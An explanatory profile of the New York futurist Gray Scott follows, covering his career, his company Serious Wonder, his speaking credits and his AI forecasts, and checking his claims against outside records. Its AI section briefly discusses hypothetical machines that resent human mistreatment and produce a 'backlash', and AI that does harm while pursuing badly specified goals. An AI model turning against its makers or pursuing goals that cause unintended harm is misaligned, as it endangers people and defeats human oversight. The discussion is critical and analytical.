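# Gray Scott: artist, futurist and founder of Serious Wonder

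## How Gray Scott says he moved from photography to futurism

Gray Scott is a futurist who works in New York. Futurists describe possible futures and advise people on them for a living, and the title requires no licence or degree. People mostly come across his name in press interviews about artificial intelligence, in a documentary, or in the many online lists of AI quotations that include two of his sentences. Before becoming a futurist, he was a commercial photographer.

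Interviewers and Scott's own profiles call him a "techno-philosopher", which is not an academic post. In April 2013 *The One Way Ticket Show*, an interview podcast, described him as a "Futurist/Neuro-Technology-Philosopher". Scott calls himself a techno-optimist, meaning someone who expects technology to improve human life on balance. The Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, lists transhumanism and the singularity among his subjects in its online profile, *Gray Scott*. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits, including ageing. The singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes hard to foresee. Scott attended and later spoke at conferences of the World Future Society, a US-based membership organisation for people interested in the future.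 It began in Washington in 1966 with the aim, according to UIA's *World Future Society (WFS)*, of serving as a "neutral clearinghouse" for ideas about the future.

Whether or not the society is neutral, its members tend to be hopeful. In Gizmodo's *The Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, a reporter at one of its conferences wrote that "futurist" can mean either a person with a positive sense of the future or a person who predicts it as a business. The reporter put the people at the conference firmly in the first group, but Scott belongs to both.

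The fullest account of Scott's move from photography to futurism is *Thinking into the Future*, an interview by Stephen Dupont, a public relations executive in Minneapolis. Dupont had first interviewed Scott, on the World Future Society's recommendation, for a magazine article, *Why You Need to Develop the Mindset of a Futurist* (2018). In the second, longer interview, Dupont mentions that scientists have "just cloned monkeys", which was news in January 2018, so it probably dates from early that year. The interview is friendly, and Dupont does not press him to name clients or give dates.

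Scott begins his account with the private art classes he took at about ten, where he learned to paint in oils. One day the teacher had the pupils close their eyes and picture a landscape with a brook, the sun and some clouds, then move the clouds and watch how the light changed on the land and water. Nobody had led him through anything like it before, and he came away believing that people can bring about whatever they are able to picture. He later read that the inventor Nikola Tesla had pictured his inventions in the same way. He was struck by Tesla's ability to control the images as well as see them, and he says this was when he realised that he was becoming a futurist.

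Scott was a professional commercial photographer until 2009, when his business "dried up" in the recession. He took a year off and travelled to Egypt, Peru and other places. During his travels he felt what he describes as a tapping on the shoulder, or a nudge, telling him to explore futurism. He began searching the web on the subject, came across an advertisement for the World Future Society's conference in Toronto, and signed up for a course there in futures writing. He told Dupont that he knew he was meant to be there as soon as he walked in.

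### What other records add

Scott's work as a photographer is fairly easy to check if he is the same Gray Scott who shot fashion in New York in the 2000s. Coverage of the photographer doesn't mention futurism, and the 2013 podcast profile, the Lifeboat profile and Scott's own website don't mention photography. The match is based on the name, the city, the trade and a more specific detail, which is that the photographer told an interviewer in 2009 that his background was in oil painting. They are probably the same man, but this evidence doesn't prove it.

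If this is the same man, other sources support his account of having worked as a photographer. *Gray Scott* (2006), a post of 29 May 2006 on John Coulthart's blog, reproduces four of his photographs. Coulthart admired the subtle Photoshop work that made the models look like showroom dummies, and the pastiches of photographic styles from earlier decades. In 2009, the blog of liveBooks, a company that sells websites to photographers, carried another photographer's description of Scott as "a great fashion photographer" and, in May, published two interviews with him.

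The first of these, *A low-price Brooklyn photo studio with a community philosophy* (Dubasik, 2009), does not quite match the story Scott told nine years later. In mid-May 2009, well into the recession, he was expanding. He had just opened Avalence Studio, 1,300 square feet in Williamsburg, Brooklyn, which he rented to other photographers for $750 a day, including lighting and styling equipment. He said other studios could start at $1,200 to $1,500 for the space alone. *Spin* magazine was his first client, and he hoped to attract ten to fifteen regular photographers and eventually hold gallery shows of young photographers' work. He did say it was "almost impossible to financially keep up", but he was complaining about the price of studio space. His example was magazine jobs he had turned down early on because he had nowhere to shoot, which does not suggest a lack of work. The business may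 well have collapsed later that year, and a new studio would have made a collapse more painful, but the interview does not document one, and Scott's account to Dupont includes no studio.

Scott didn't tell Dupont what year he went to Toronto, but other records suggest it was 2012. The society's announcement, reprinted in Ethical Markets' *The Next Steps for Moving from Vision to Action*, dates the conference to 27–29 July 2012, a year after the one in Vancouver. The list of ten courses that Christian copied onto the blog *Learning Ecosystems* includes a "Futurist Writers' Workshop", which fits the course Scott remembers. The place and the order of events also fit his account, though neither source confirms that he attended.

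His memory of the crowd's size is less accurate. He recalled about 2,000 people, but the University of Houston's futures programme, in *Houston Futures Studies at the World Future Society General Assembly 2012* (2012), expected over 1,000. Afterwards, *News from the Future* (2012) put attendance at over 700, and Rux (2012), in a different post with the same title, described the annual gathering as one of 500 to 600 experts. The error is harmless, but it is a reason to be cautious about other round numbers in the interview.

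The date matters more than the head count because it leaves a gap of about two years that Scott does not describe. A year off that began in 2009 would have ended around 2010, and Toronto was in July 2012. By 10 April 2013, less than nine months after Toronto, The One Way Ticket Show was introducing him as a professional member of the society, a contributing blogger for its magazine *The Futurist*, and editorial director of Serious Wonder, the futurism website he founded. Either he did all this in that time, or he had started before the conference he remembers as the beginning.

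Only Scott can report the nudge or what the cloud exercise meant to him, and there is no particular reason to doubt that he remembers them this way. But he told the story after some years as a professional futurist, when an interviewer asked what in his childhood connected with that work, and people who are asked that question usually find something. Moving clouds about in his head as a boy would fit equally well into the life story of a photographer or a painter. His account is good evidence of how he understands his own career, but it is weak evidence that the painting class caused anything, and it cannot establish how well the photography business was doing or why it ended.

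In the second liveBooks interview, *Gray Scott* (2009), posted by Melissa Dubasik, the photographer said he was a photographer only "by trade" and that his work as a whole made him feel he was an artist. He described a new picture in which a woman is the executioner and a man is naked and vulnerable, and said he hoped to finish a series of fine-art photographs in six months to a year. It is unclear whether he did. Gray Scott's website describes him as "a futurist, philosopher, and artist" and lists talks, videos and a book essay, but no artworks or exhibitions. If the photographer and the futurist are the same man, there are dated photographs from 2006 and 2009, but the only evidence of his work as an artist since then is his own word and a label in his profiles.

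### How he works

Scott says he has kept a photographer's habit of holding a picture in his head. He used to imagine an image and then make it, and as a futurist he imagines something like life on Mars, then inhabits the idea and shapes it.

Scott's method begins with visualising the future in fine detail. He gave Dupont the example of walking down a street in 2040 and imagining what the houses look like, whether there is grass and what colour it is, what the streets are made of, and how the air smells. He wants people to do this for several futures. He generally works up to fifty years ahead, though the picture becomes more "pixelated" the further he looks.

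The next step is to study history, including the history of forecasting, because a futurist can learn from earlier predictions how other futurists think. After that, Scott wants people to follow research before it turns into products. He thinks the technology inside a gadget shown at the Consumer Electronics Show, the big annual trade fair, is often at least ten years old. His example of early research is a team that used deep neural networks, the layered software behind much of modern AI, to capture an image of what a person was remembering. He extrapolates from this to three-dimensional video of memories. The last step is practice, and he advises writing about the future and living it full-time. He says every conversation he has is about the future.

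Scott always attaches a "why" to the forecasts he gives clients. He says corporate clients typically want both the forecast and to know how he reached it.

He illustrates this with a client who asks about the future of the aeroplane. Scott tries to shift the client's attention from the outside of the aeroplane to the cabin, which he pictures without windows. Small LCD displays cover the interior and show what is outside, so that passengers seem to be riding on the air. The "why" is that engineers are looking for ways to cut costs, and an aeroplane without windows would cost less to build, weigh less and need less maintenance.

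This is better than a good deal of futurism, because Scott names a technology and gives someone a motive to pay for it. But displays cost money, add weight, draw power and break down, and he does not compare these drawbacks with the saving. Nor does he discuss what happens in the cabin when the screens fail, or whether a safety regulator would accept the design. He gives no date and says only that we "may have" such aeroplanes in the future, so no outcome could show the prediction to be wrong.

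The problem is not limited to aeroplanes. None of the steps involves estimating how likely a future is or counting how many old forecasts came true. Visualising may make this worse, since each added detail makes a story feel more real but lowers the chance that it will happen exactly that way. The painting class taught that what you can see you can make happen, which is a reasonable thing to tell a painter, who controls the canvas, but a forecaster has no such control over the airline industry.

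Scott could reply that his job is to open up possibilities. Jay Ogilvy, a co-founder of the consultancy Global Business Network, made a similar case at the Toronto conference. He argued for what he called the "scenaric stance", which means holding hopeful and gloomy futures in mind together without committing to either. *News from the Future* has a long summary of the talk. By Ogilvy's standard, a missing date is not a fault. But the windowless aeroplane would then be a prompt for discussion, and Scott says his corporate clients typically want a forecast.

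### Influences, and technology as part of nature

When asked who had influenced him, Scott named the transhumanist writer FM-2030, born Fereidoun M. Esfandiary; Alan Watts, who wrote about Buddhism for Western readers; Terence McKenna, who wrote about psychedelics; the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke; Alvin Toffler, the author of *Future Shock*; the technology writer Kevin Kelly; and the astronomer Carl Sagan.

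Watts's influence is the easiest to see in what Scott says. Scott credits Watts with making his forecasts more balanced, and he told Dupont that he sees a constant movement between creation and destruction, light and darkness. He therefore expects pockets of utopia and dystopia rather than one or the other, with a person in Ohio living through a different future from a person in Saudi Arabia. The photographer of 2009 also liked "polarity", such as hot and cold or good and bad, which is one more small reason to think he and the futurist are the same man. When Dupont asked whether futurists must always advocate positive futures, Scott did not quite agree. He said people should trust themselves to adapt to change, even after a nuclear war. This is an odd sort of optimism, since it concerns how people would cope and leaves open how bad things might get.

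Toffler's *Future Shock* was about people overwhelmed by too much change in too short a time, and Scott's main argument for thinking ahead is similar. He says that change as great as moving someone from the year 900 to a Mars colony in 2040 is not far off, and that many people are ignoring it. He also wrote an essay, "Technological Hallucinations", for *After Shock*, a collection marking fifty years of Toffler's book. The essay is about contact lenses and brain implants that alter what people perceive. He had already described a version of this idea to Dupont for the magazine article, with lenses that make everyone the wearer meets look like a dragon. Scott also draws on Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey*, reading the scene in which an ape touches the black monolith as a metaphor for people now meeting the digital world through devices such as the iPhone.

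Scott often returns to the idea that technology belongs to nature. He told Dupont that technology is "a reflection of humanity and the cosmos". In a video listed in Lifeboat Foundation's *Archive for the ‘futurist’ tag*, he presents it as built into the universe, already there before anyone discovers it. Scott (2021) opened his podcast, *Futuristic Now*, with an episode called "We Are Nature And Nature Is Technological". A week later he made the argument most fully on The Paracast, a radio show about the paranormal. The show's summary, *Gray Scott* (2021), quotes him on the hexagon on Saturn, African fractals and the Fibonacci sequence in plants, which he treats as evidence that numerical patterns surround us and that we have barely begun to recognise them.

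The hexagon is a natural pattern in Saturn's atmosphere, while African fractals are repeating designs that people made. Fibonacci numbers appear in the way many plants arrange their leaves and seeds, though not in "every plant on Earth", as Scott claims. The examples are all regular, but regularity alone doesn't make something technology, since snowflakes are also regular and are not tools.

Humans are animals, so a telephone is in one sense as natural as a bird's nest, but very little follows from this, because nerve gas is natural in that sense too. Scott makes a bolder claim in the video, that inventions are already there in the universe, waiting. If that is true, their arrival starts to look like a matter of time, which is a convenient belief for a forecaster. Kelly argued something similar in *What Technology Wants* (2010), which treats technology as a continuation of the evolution of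 life, and Scott may have picked up the idea there. The patterns on Saturn and in sunflowers do not establish that inventions already exist in the universe.

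## Serious Wonder, his speaker profiles and what outside records confirm

Serious Wonder was already running in April 2013, when The One Way Ticket Show introduced Scott as Serious Wonder's editorial director. The clearest early description of the business is in a biography that accompanies Scott's video *The SexBot Revolution* (2013). It lists him as founder and editorial director of *SERIOUS*, an online magazine of "futurist philosophy, technology and consciousness" produced by his New York company, Serious Wonder Media. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank with many transhumanist contributors, reposted the video in November 2013. People soon used "Serious Wonder" for the company, the magazine and the website.

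The business also made videos. *The SexBot Revolution*, which first appeared in June 2013, is about humanoid sex robots and what would follow if advanced AI gave them feelings. Another video is about digital immortality.

B.J. Murphy, a writer who worked with Serious Wonder, reposted articles from it on a personal blog, and an archived copy from September 2014 gives a fair idea of what the magazine ran. The newest is *The New Apple Watch Flirts With Bio-Computing*. Murphy reasoned that other sites would cover Apple's new products "top to bottom", so a futurist magazine should look at what the watch might lead to. Murphy marked five other posts there as Serious Wonder articles, about a Dyson robot vacuum cleaner, an experiment in brain-to-brain communication, an app for trying on wedding dresses, the free online release of Richard Feynman's physics lectures, and whether space travel is worth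 the money.

Most of this is technology news written with some enthusiasm, and the wedding app and the Feynman lectures have little to do with futurism. The brain-to-brain article shows the site's style at its weakest, opening with the claim that telepathy is "now a thing". In the experiment, one person in India sent the words "hola" and "ciao" in binary code to three people in France, through machines attached to their heads. The result is real, but it is closer to telegraphy than to telepathy. The space article is better because Murphy addresses readers' objection that Earth's own problems should be paid for first, and responds that NASA's budget is small.

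Murphy reposted only their own work, so the blog cannot show how many other people wrote for the magazine or how many people read it.

The last dated sign of activity is from September 2015, when IEET's *The Future of Business* introduced Murphy as a futurist working with Serious Wonder and other organisations. By January 2021, Scott was sending podcast listeners to grayscott.com and to social media accounts in his own name. His website did not mention Serious Wonder in November 2025, and his podcast's pages do not mention it either. A founder would normally list his media company, so Scott had probably wound it down or lost interest in it by 2021, though none of these sources gives a closing date.

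### The speaker profiles

A speaker profile is a biography that an agency or organisation publishes to win bookings, usually from text the speaker supplies. The London Speaker Bureau's profile, *Gray Scott*, is typical. Scott's website directs speaking enquiries to the bureau, which has an interest in making him sound impressive.

The bureau's text matches the Lifeboat Foundation's profile almost word for word. Both list the same ten media credits in the same order, the same three conferences and the same eighteen speaking subjects, which range from life extension and artificial wombs to biomimetic design. They also both describe him as "quickly becoming widely recognized" as one of the most exciting futurists of our time. The two profiles evidently come from the same text, so a claim that appears in both has only one source.

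Neither profile has a date, but the media credits suggest when the shared text was written. In May 2014 a friend of Scott's published a post titled *Gray Scott* on the blog *Malinism*. Its biography includes all ten of those credits and three more, among them the local television news on Fox 5 in New York. People who write these biographies tend to add credits and seldom remove them, so the shared text is probably older than the post. It would then date from between April 2013, when The One Way Ticket Show interviewed him, and May 2014. If so, the bureau has been describing Scott as "quickly becoming" well known for over ten years.

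| Profile | Date | Titles | Main claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott's biography at IEET | November 2013 | Futurist, technology philosopher, speaker, artist, writer; founder and editorial director | Runs the magazine *SERIOUS*; blogs for *The Futurist* |
| London Speaker Bureau and Lifeboat Foundation | Undated, probably 2013–14 | Futurist, techno-philosopher, speaker, writer; founder and CEO | Helps organise the NY Futurists Meetup; first book in progress; "the world's leading expert" (bureau only) |
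| *Malinism* post | May 2014 | Futurist, techno-philosopher, writer, artist; founder and editorial director | Co-executive producer of a documentary; adviser on a science-fiction film |
| Scott's own website | Stored November 2025; text probably from about 2019–20 | Futurist, philosopher, artist | "One of the world's leading experts"; NASA talk; AT&T and other large clients |

Scott seems to have used the titles editorial director and CEO at Serious Wonder at about the same time, so the dates do not support a promotion from one to the other. He may have used both because, according to his IEET biography, he edited the magazine and owned the company that produced it. Later, Fox News called him CEO and CBS News called him founder. One person could hold all these titles at a small business, but they do not show how large Serious Wonder was.

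The claim to be "the world's leading expert in the field of emerging technology" is harder to defend. Emerging technology includes gene editing, batteries, robotics and quantum computing, and nobody leads in all of it. The phrase doesn't appear in the Lifeboat biography, so either the bureau added it or Scott supplied it for the bureau's use. His own website makes the milder but still large claim that he is "one of the world's leading experts". None of the four biographies mentions a degree, a research post or a technical publication. The bureau refers clients who want to know about his credentials to the biography and videos on its page, so they would be checking its claims against its own promotional material.

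According to the older text, Scott was also "currently working on his first book", about the future of technology and consciousness. The books section of his website lists only *After Shock*, the collection about Alvin Toffler to which he contributed an essay, so he had probably not published his own book when he wrote the page. The bureau still describes it as in progress.

Dupont introduced him as an adviser to the Lifeboat Foundation. The foundation publishes his profile, which supports some connection, but the profile is a general biography and doesn't describe any advice he gave. The claim that he co-organised the NY Futurists Meetup comes from the shared text. The claim is modest and plausible, since someone with a futurism magazine in New York would have had good reason to do it.

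### *The Future of Work and Death*

Scott's best-documented credit is *The Future of Work and Death*, an 88-minute British documentary about how automation may affect employment and how medicine and computing may affect ageing and mortality. Sean Blacknell and Wayne Walsh wrote and directed it. It opened at the Raindance Film Festival in London in September 2016, played at Rotterdam and other festivals, and came out on iTunes and Amazon in May 2017.

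Scott appears as an interviewee in the film *The Future of Work and Death*. On its page for the film, the American distributor First Run Features lists "futurist Gray Scott" among the "knowledgeable but endearingly eccentric experts", along with the novelist Will Self, the transhumanist Zoltan Istvan and the neuroscientist Rudolph Tanzi.

Sources give him different producing credits on the film. The *Malinism* post lists him as co-executive producer and futurist adviser, Cinema Sentries' *The Future of Work and Death DVD Review* as executive producer, and Apple TV's *The Future of Work and Death* simply as producer. These differences are probably unimportant, since websites often shorten film credits. All three sources confirm that he had a producing credit, but none explains what he did to earn it.

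Producing credits on this film are weaker evidence than usual, because the film-makers raised money on Kickstarter and offered backers producer credits and listings on IMDb, the main online database of film credits. Scott didn't necessarily buy his credit, since he was already co-executive producer during the campaign and wrote a pitch for it, which his friend published.

In the pitch, Scott wrote that scientists had reversed ageing in mice, that "age reversal has arrived" and that human trials might start as soon as the following year. The trial forecast is one of his few with a date, and he hedged it with "may". His claim that age reversal had already arrived is worse, because researchers had reversed some signs of ageing in mice, which is not the same as making an old mouse young and is far from doing so in a person.

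Darcy Staniforth, who reviewed the DVD for Cinema Sentries, objected to the film's "experts" and often put the word in quotation marks. Staniforth looked up their credentials but found some of them unclear. A number had graduate degrees, but others were "self-named experts" in subjects of doubtful academic standing. Staniforth felt that viewers were meant to trust these people because the film-makers had put them in a film. Staniforth named Scott as one of the "experts" but criticised only Istvan and Aubrey de Grey, a gerontologist who wants to end ageing, in detail. Staniforth also criticised the shortage of people of colour in the film, and the assumption that life-extending treatments would eventually reach the poor when enough food for everyone does not.

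The complaint about credentials is too harsh on the cast as a whole, which includes Tanzi, a professor at Harvard, and Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London. It is fairer to Scott, who gave himself the title "futurist" and was an executive producer of the film that presented him as an expert. He was already part of the production, so his inclusion doesn't reflect the judgment a film crew makes when it chooses a stranger from a crowded field.

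Other reviewers liked the film. In a review titled *The Future of Work and Death* for the trade magazine *Video Librarian*, Keogh called the film "equally thrilling and terrifying" and highly recommended it to libraries. Keogh did not discuss the experts' qualifications, so the two reviews disagree about the film's quality but not about Scott.

The *Malinism* biography also describes Scott as futurist adviser on *Embers*, a science-fiction film then in production. This fits what he told Dupont about consulting for film and television producers, but the biography appeared in a friend's fundraising post and is hardly independent of him.

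### The talks

Scott's website lists ten talks between 2014 and 2019. Seven entries link to YouTube videos, so a prospective client can check those entries.

The talk in South Korea has the best outside support. William & Mary Law School's *Professor Lederer Participates in International Symposium Hosted by Supreme Court of Korea* confirms that the court held an International Judicial Symposium in autumn 2016. Its theme was the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a popular name for the changes that AI, robotics and related technologies may bring, and its implications for society and the law. Another speaker wrote about the event in *Seoul Searching* (2016), published on the American legal news site Above the Law. The writer was impressed that the organisers had invited people from outside the law, citing Oren Etzioni, a leading AI researcher, and Scott, "a futurist and 'techno-philosopher'".

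This is good evidence because the writer was there as a speaker and had no reason to promote Scott. It also shows that a serious institution wanted to hear from him, though not that the judges considered him an expert on Etzioni's level. The writer's point was that the court wanted outsiders, and a futurist is a fairly safe choice of outsider.

Scott lists a keynote at the World Future Society's 2014 conference. *WorldFuture 2014* (2014), a reposted copy of the society's event page, names three keynote speakers, and he is not among them. The forecaster Paul Saffo gave the opening keynote, and Lee Rainie of the Pew Research Center and the illustrator Steven M. Johnson gave the luncheon keynotes. Scott does not appear elsewhere on the page, but it covers only the highlights and mentions "many more" sessions, so he could easily have spoken in one of them. He could also have given the main talk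 at a smaller event within the conference. Most likely, he gave a talk and called it a keynote, as professional speakers often do. That is still a reason for caution about the three other keynotes on his list: a media conference in Warsaw in 2014, the ReTec conference in Miami in 2018, and a CoreNet Global event at Boston University in 2019.

The bureau and Lifeboat profiles mention one of Scott's older talks, at Connector Con NYC, and the *Malinism* blogger corroborates it. The blogger describes first meeting Scott there and talking about quantum physics over lunch before learning that he was the keynote speaker. The blogger became a friend and later promoted the documentary, but mentions the keynote only in passing, and there is little reason to doubt it.

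The two most prestigious institutions on the list are London Business School (2015) and NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston (2019). Both entries have video links, but neither includes a title or identifies who invited him. Business schools and NASA centres host many outside speakers, and an invitation could as easily come from a student club or staff group as from the leadership. The NASA talk opens the second paragraph of his website's biography. Readers could infer that NASA consulted him about the future of space travel, but the text contains no such claim.

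The rest of the list is a retail conference in New York, an event called Dancing With Disruption in London and a session at the New York branch of Soho House, a private members' club. These are ordinary bookings for a working speaker, and nobody would gain much by inventing them.

### Clients, press and the podcast

Scott's website states that he has "worked with and consulted for numerous FORTUNE 500 companies". It names one, AT&T, for work on its "recent YOU WILL campaign". AT&T first used that slogan in 1990s advertisements that predicted technologies such as electronic books and video calls, so it would make sense to hire a futurist for a revival. This statement doesn't describe his role, which could have been shaping the forecasts, appearing in a video or attending one meeting.

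He told Dupont that companies ask him questions such as "What is the future of food?" and that he helps them imagine possible futures and their own role in them. He did not name a client there either. Consultants often sign agreements that prevent them from naming clients, so his silence is not suspicious, but his word is the only evidence for "numerous".

The essay in *After Shock* is easier to assess. The book's organiser, the Abundant World Institute, worked with established futurist bodies, including the Institute for the Future and the Association of Professional Futurists, so a place in it would put Scott among professional futurists. On his website, a link to order the book appears directly above an announcement that still describes it as forthcoming. The book marked the fiftieth anniversary of *Future Shock*, published in 1970, and the site's list of talks stops in 2019. The site's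 text therefore probably dates from about 2019 or 2020, and "recent" in the sentence about AT&T may mean recent at that time.

The press credits on Scott's website differ greatly from those in his early profiles. The early profiles list the *New York Post* and *Psychology Today* alongside small futurist outlets such as *H+ Magazine*, Brighter Brains and London Futurists. The website omits most of the small outlets and adds CBS News, *Fortune*, *Forbes*, *Wired*, *Vanity Fair*, *The Washington Post*, the History Channel and others. According to the site, he has "frequently appeared in and been interviewed by" all the outlets it lists.

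That wording covers many kinds of appearance. IEET is on both lists, and its 2013 page consists of a video Scott had made himself, with his biography underneath. This counts as an appearance, but no journalist there interviewed him. The One Way Ticket Show interviewed him, as its 2013 introduction confirms, and CBS News interviewed him about artificial intelligence. The website lists the remaining outlets by name and logo, without headlines or dates, so a reader cannot tell a long interview from a single quoted sentence. A June 2017 *Fortune* feature on automation does not include him, but he may well have appeared in a different article.

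Some appearances he left off the list have better support. Frank Diana's *Brave New World of Digital Ethics* records Scott as a fellow guest on a business radio show. Diana is a futurist at Tata Consultancy Services, a large Indian technology company. The episode's description opens with a line attributed to Lao Tzu, that people who predict don't have knowledge, but the quotation beside Scott's name describes prediction as the brain's main function and "the foundation of intelligence".

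In January 2021 Scott turned his video series, *Futuristic Now*, into a podcast. Its description advertised weekly episodes with "Gray and guests". Scott released five episodes between 3 January and 5 February and then stopped, and the episode descriptions don't name any guests. The first episode was about nature and technology. The others covered conscious machines, the digital hive mind, the idea that we live in a simulation, and a "solarpunk" future of vertical farms, lab-grown meat and 3D-printed houses. In the episode on conscious machines, he asks whether it would be ethical to enslave machines that can feel pain and fear. In the hive mind episode, he argues that the web is already an early version of a digital hive mind.

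By July 2025 the podcast's host page showed about 2,100 downloads, or roughly 420 an episode over more than four years. That is a small audience for someone whose website calls him a world-leading expert, although the count excludes YouTube viewers. *FUTURISTIC NOW with Gray Scott* (2021), the show's listing on Apple Podcasts, has four reviews, all warm and all from its first two months. One is from a listener who had followed his work for years.

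Scott kept giving interviews after his own show stopped. In October 2023 he spent an hour on *Hyperscale*, Briar Prestidge's podcast, discussing whether we live in a digital simulation. The episode's description, listed in Ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of gray scott*, still introduces him as a futurist and techno-philosopher.

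## What he has told the press about artificial intelligence

Scott gave his two fullest press interviews about artificial intelligence to Fox News and CBS News. He timed several of his forecasts from the day he spoke, so the interview dates matter, but neither is obvious.

Dvorkin (2017), in *Futurist*, asked Scott on behalf of Fox News which films had got AI right. Neill Blomkamp's *Chappie*, about a robot that learns about the world step by step, prompted the interview. The printable version is dated 17 August 2017, but Dvorkin writes as if *Chappie* were still to open on 6 March. In Fortune's *Forget the naysayers robots pose no threat to humanity these experts say* (2015), published on 5 March, the film is "due out March 6". Dvorkin also treats the Future of Life Institute's January 2015 open letter on AI research as current news. The interview therefore dates from early 2015, and the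 later date is probably an accident of the website.

CBS News' *Maybe artificial intelligence won't destroy us after all* is undated. The interviewer calls *The Future of Work and Death* "upcoming", so the conversation took place before the film opened in September 2016. Scott mentions "whoever the next president of the United States is" and describes the Echo, Amazon's talking speaker, as new. Amazon began selling it in late 2014, so he was speaking in 2015 or the first eight months of 2016.

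He also discussed his "concerns" about AI on Fox 5, the New York television station. IEET's *Futurist Gray Scott on Artificial Intelligence* (2015) announces the interview in one sentence, without describing the concerns. Fox 5 was already among his media credits in May 2014, so either he appeared twice or the interview was more than a year old when IEET posted it in the summer of 2015.

### Three stages, and machines that resemble their makers

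Scott told CBS News that AI would arrive in three stages. He placed the Echo in the first stage, "soft" AI, which people had coded to do certain tasks and which could not change itself or make its own choices. In the second stage, which he expected within five to ten years, systems would start copying themselves and updating their own software. The final stage would be a "true deep" AI that learns on its own, has feelings and is aware of the world. He cited other people's estimates for this stage, which ranged from 20 to 50 years. He had told Dvorkin that "true", autonomous AI was 25 to 30 years away, "if it even happens that soon".

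The scheme is easy to follow, but its final stage combines abilities, such as learning and feeling, that could arrive separately. Machines were learning from data well before 2015, and Scott himself told Dvorkin that early versions of machines that learn for themselves were already on the market. Researchers have no agreed test for feelings in a machine, so people may never agree on when his final stage has begun.

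He is more careful about ethics, which he divides into software and robots. For software, his main question is whether Amazon or the user owns what an assistant learns about the user. For robots, he asks whether people want a machine that has empathy or one that just follows directions. He thinks the answer should depend on the job, so a military robot needs different ethics from a care robot. His example is a robot sent to kill someone in a crowded market, which would have to choose between shooting and waiting until the target has left the crowd. He says that programmers can only write rules for so many situations, and that at some point the machine has to decide for itself.

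This is a good example of a real weakness in writing rules in advance. But Scott doesn't say what the robot should do, and he skips an obvious alternative, which is to have it stop and ask a person.

His favourite idea about AI is that it will mirror the people who make it. He told CBS News that "everything we are" will end up in the machines "no matter what we do", so he expected neither perfect, benevolent creatures nor "baby-eating machines". On this view, people who fear AI are really afraid of themselves. The idea of mirroring fits today's language models well, since they learn from enormous quantities of human writing and pick up our prejudices along with our knowledge. His explanation of the fear is weaker, because a person can be afraid of a machine simply because it might do harm.

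"No matter what we do" is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the interview. If makers cannot affect what goes into the machines, there is no point in choosing one set of ethics for soldiers and another for carers, or in following the advice he later gave Dupont, to create machines with empathy for other living beings if we want a peaceful future.

When CBS News asked whether intelligent robots should eventually have the same rights as humans, Scott described machines that recognise themselves as persons and ask to be free, but he didn't answer yes or no. He warned that if people treat these machines as second-class citizens, the machines will see people as oppressors. He said what happens next depends on the morals people have encoded, and that machines with a strong sense of pride and ego would produce "a backlash".

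That is more a warning about human safety than a case for rights. If a machine can suffer, mistreating it is wrong whether or not it can retaliate. And if the backlash is the only worry, his answer suggests a simpler fix than citizenship, which is building machines without pride.

### Why he doubts that AI will kill us

Scott told Dvorkin that *The Terminator* was "way off". He expected a system with superhuman intelligence to disrupt our culture but not to be violent, and he liked *Chappie* because it is about how badly people might react. When CBS News asked him about Elon Musk's warnings, he called the concern valid but doubted that machines would kill us, because doing so is "not a good economic model" for them and he knew of nobody "setting out to code to kill the maker".

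The economic reason assumes that machines need people, presumably as customers or workers. Scott's own prediction that machines will do most of the work undermines this assumption, because the more they do, the less they will need people.

His other reason deals only with malice, but software can go wrong without it, as ordinary bugs do. Most AI safety researchers worry about a capable system that does harm while pursuing a badly specified goal, meaning one that leaves out something its makers care about. Stephen Hawking, whom CBS had cited as one of the pessimists, said in 2015 that the risk is competence, not malice, and that someone building a hydroelectric dam may flood an anthill without hating ants. About a year before Scott spoke to Fox, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, dismissed the film version of the danger in Metro US's *Will the rise of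 artificial intelligence mean the end of civilization?* He called the Terminator "an armored bear" and said that "the real risk is the intelligence". He wouldn't put the chance of disaster below 1 per cent, and he thought even 1 per cent was worth working on.

So Scott was arguing against a position that few specialists held. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute behind the open letter, was just as tired of it. In *CBS takes on AI* (2015), he praised a television segment for avoiding the "robots-will-turn-evil" message.

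In a video from about 2018, Scott himself came close to expressing the worry about unintended harm. In the transcript posted by the Lifeboat Foundation, he says that future AI systems may draw people into simulated worlds and that "some may do it on purpose and some by accident". He would have had to answer CBS's question about Musk differently if he had allowed for accidents there.

Despite his optimism, Scott told Dvorkin that it was good to be having the conversation before AI became part of the culture, and he asked what algorithms could keep it from turning violent "if that is in fact where it goes". He thought Hawking and the letter's signatories were asking for that conversation rather than predicting destruction. This is a fair reading of the letter, which set out research priorities, but it understates the warning from Hawking, who had told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end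 of the human race".

By October 2023 Scott sounded less sure that things would turn out well. On Prestidge, in *Hyperscale*, the podcast about simulation, he predicted "incredible magical things" and also "horrible, horrific things that AI can do because it's reflecting who we are". He had used the same mirror idea in 2015, when he also predicted that superhuman AI would not be violent. Those two claims never fitted well, because an AI that faithfully reflected humanity would reflect its violence too. The 2023 prediction is more consistent, but it could hardly turn out false, since almost any important technology does some good and some harm.

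### Jobs, and how the forecasts turned out

Scott told CBS News that automation would be "in full swing" by 2018 and that, according to some estimates, it could replace half of our jobs. He expected an "unemployment valley" followed by new work, such as coding or maintaining robots, and he wanted schools to start preparing people at once. After that, he expected what he called the "Star Trek" future, in which machines produce the necessities and people are free to be poets or artists. He thought the biggest challenge would be public anger, and he imagined protesters burning down a hotel because only robots worked there.

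Scott says little about money. He goes straight from automating the production of necessities to people no longer needing jobs to provide for their families, and skips the questions in between, which make up most of the politics of automation. A factory worker replaced by a machine loses the wage as well as the drudgery, and whether that worker can afford to write poetry depends on who owns the machine and what the owner does with the proceeds.

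The half-of-all-jobs figure was at the high end of the estimates then in circulation. The description of Malcolm Out Loud's *Futurist Gray Scott* (2016), a podcast on which he appeared that February, cited a World Economic Forum estimate of over five million jobs lost by 2020, and another that robots would take about 35 per cent of jobs within 20 years. Half of American jobs would have been about 75 million. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, average employment rose from about 149 million in 2015 to 156 million in 2018, while unemployment fell from 5.3 to 3.9 per cent. These figures show that there was no unemployment valley by 2018, but not that he was wrong about automation, which can spread while employment grows.

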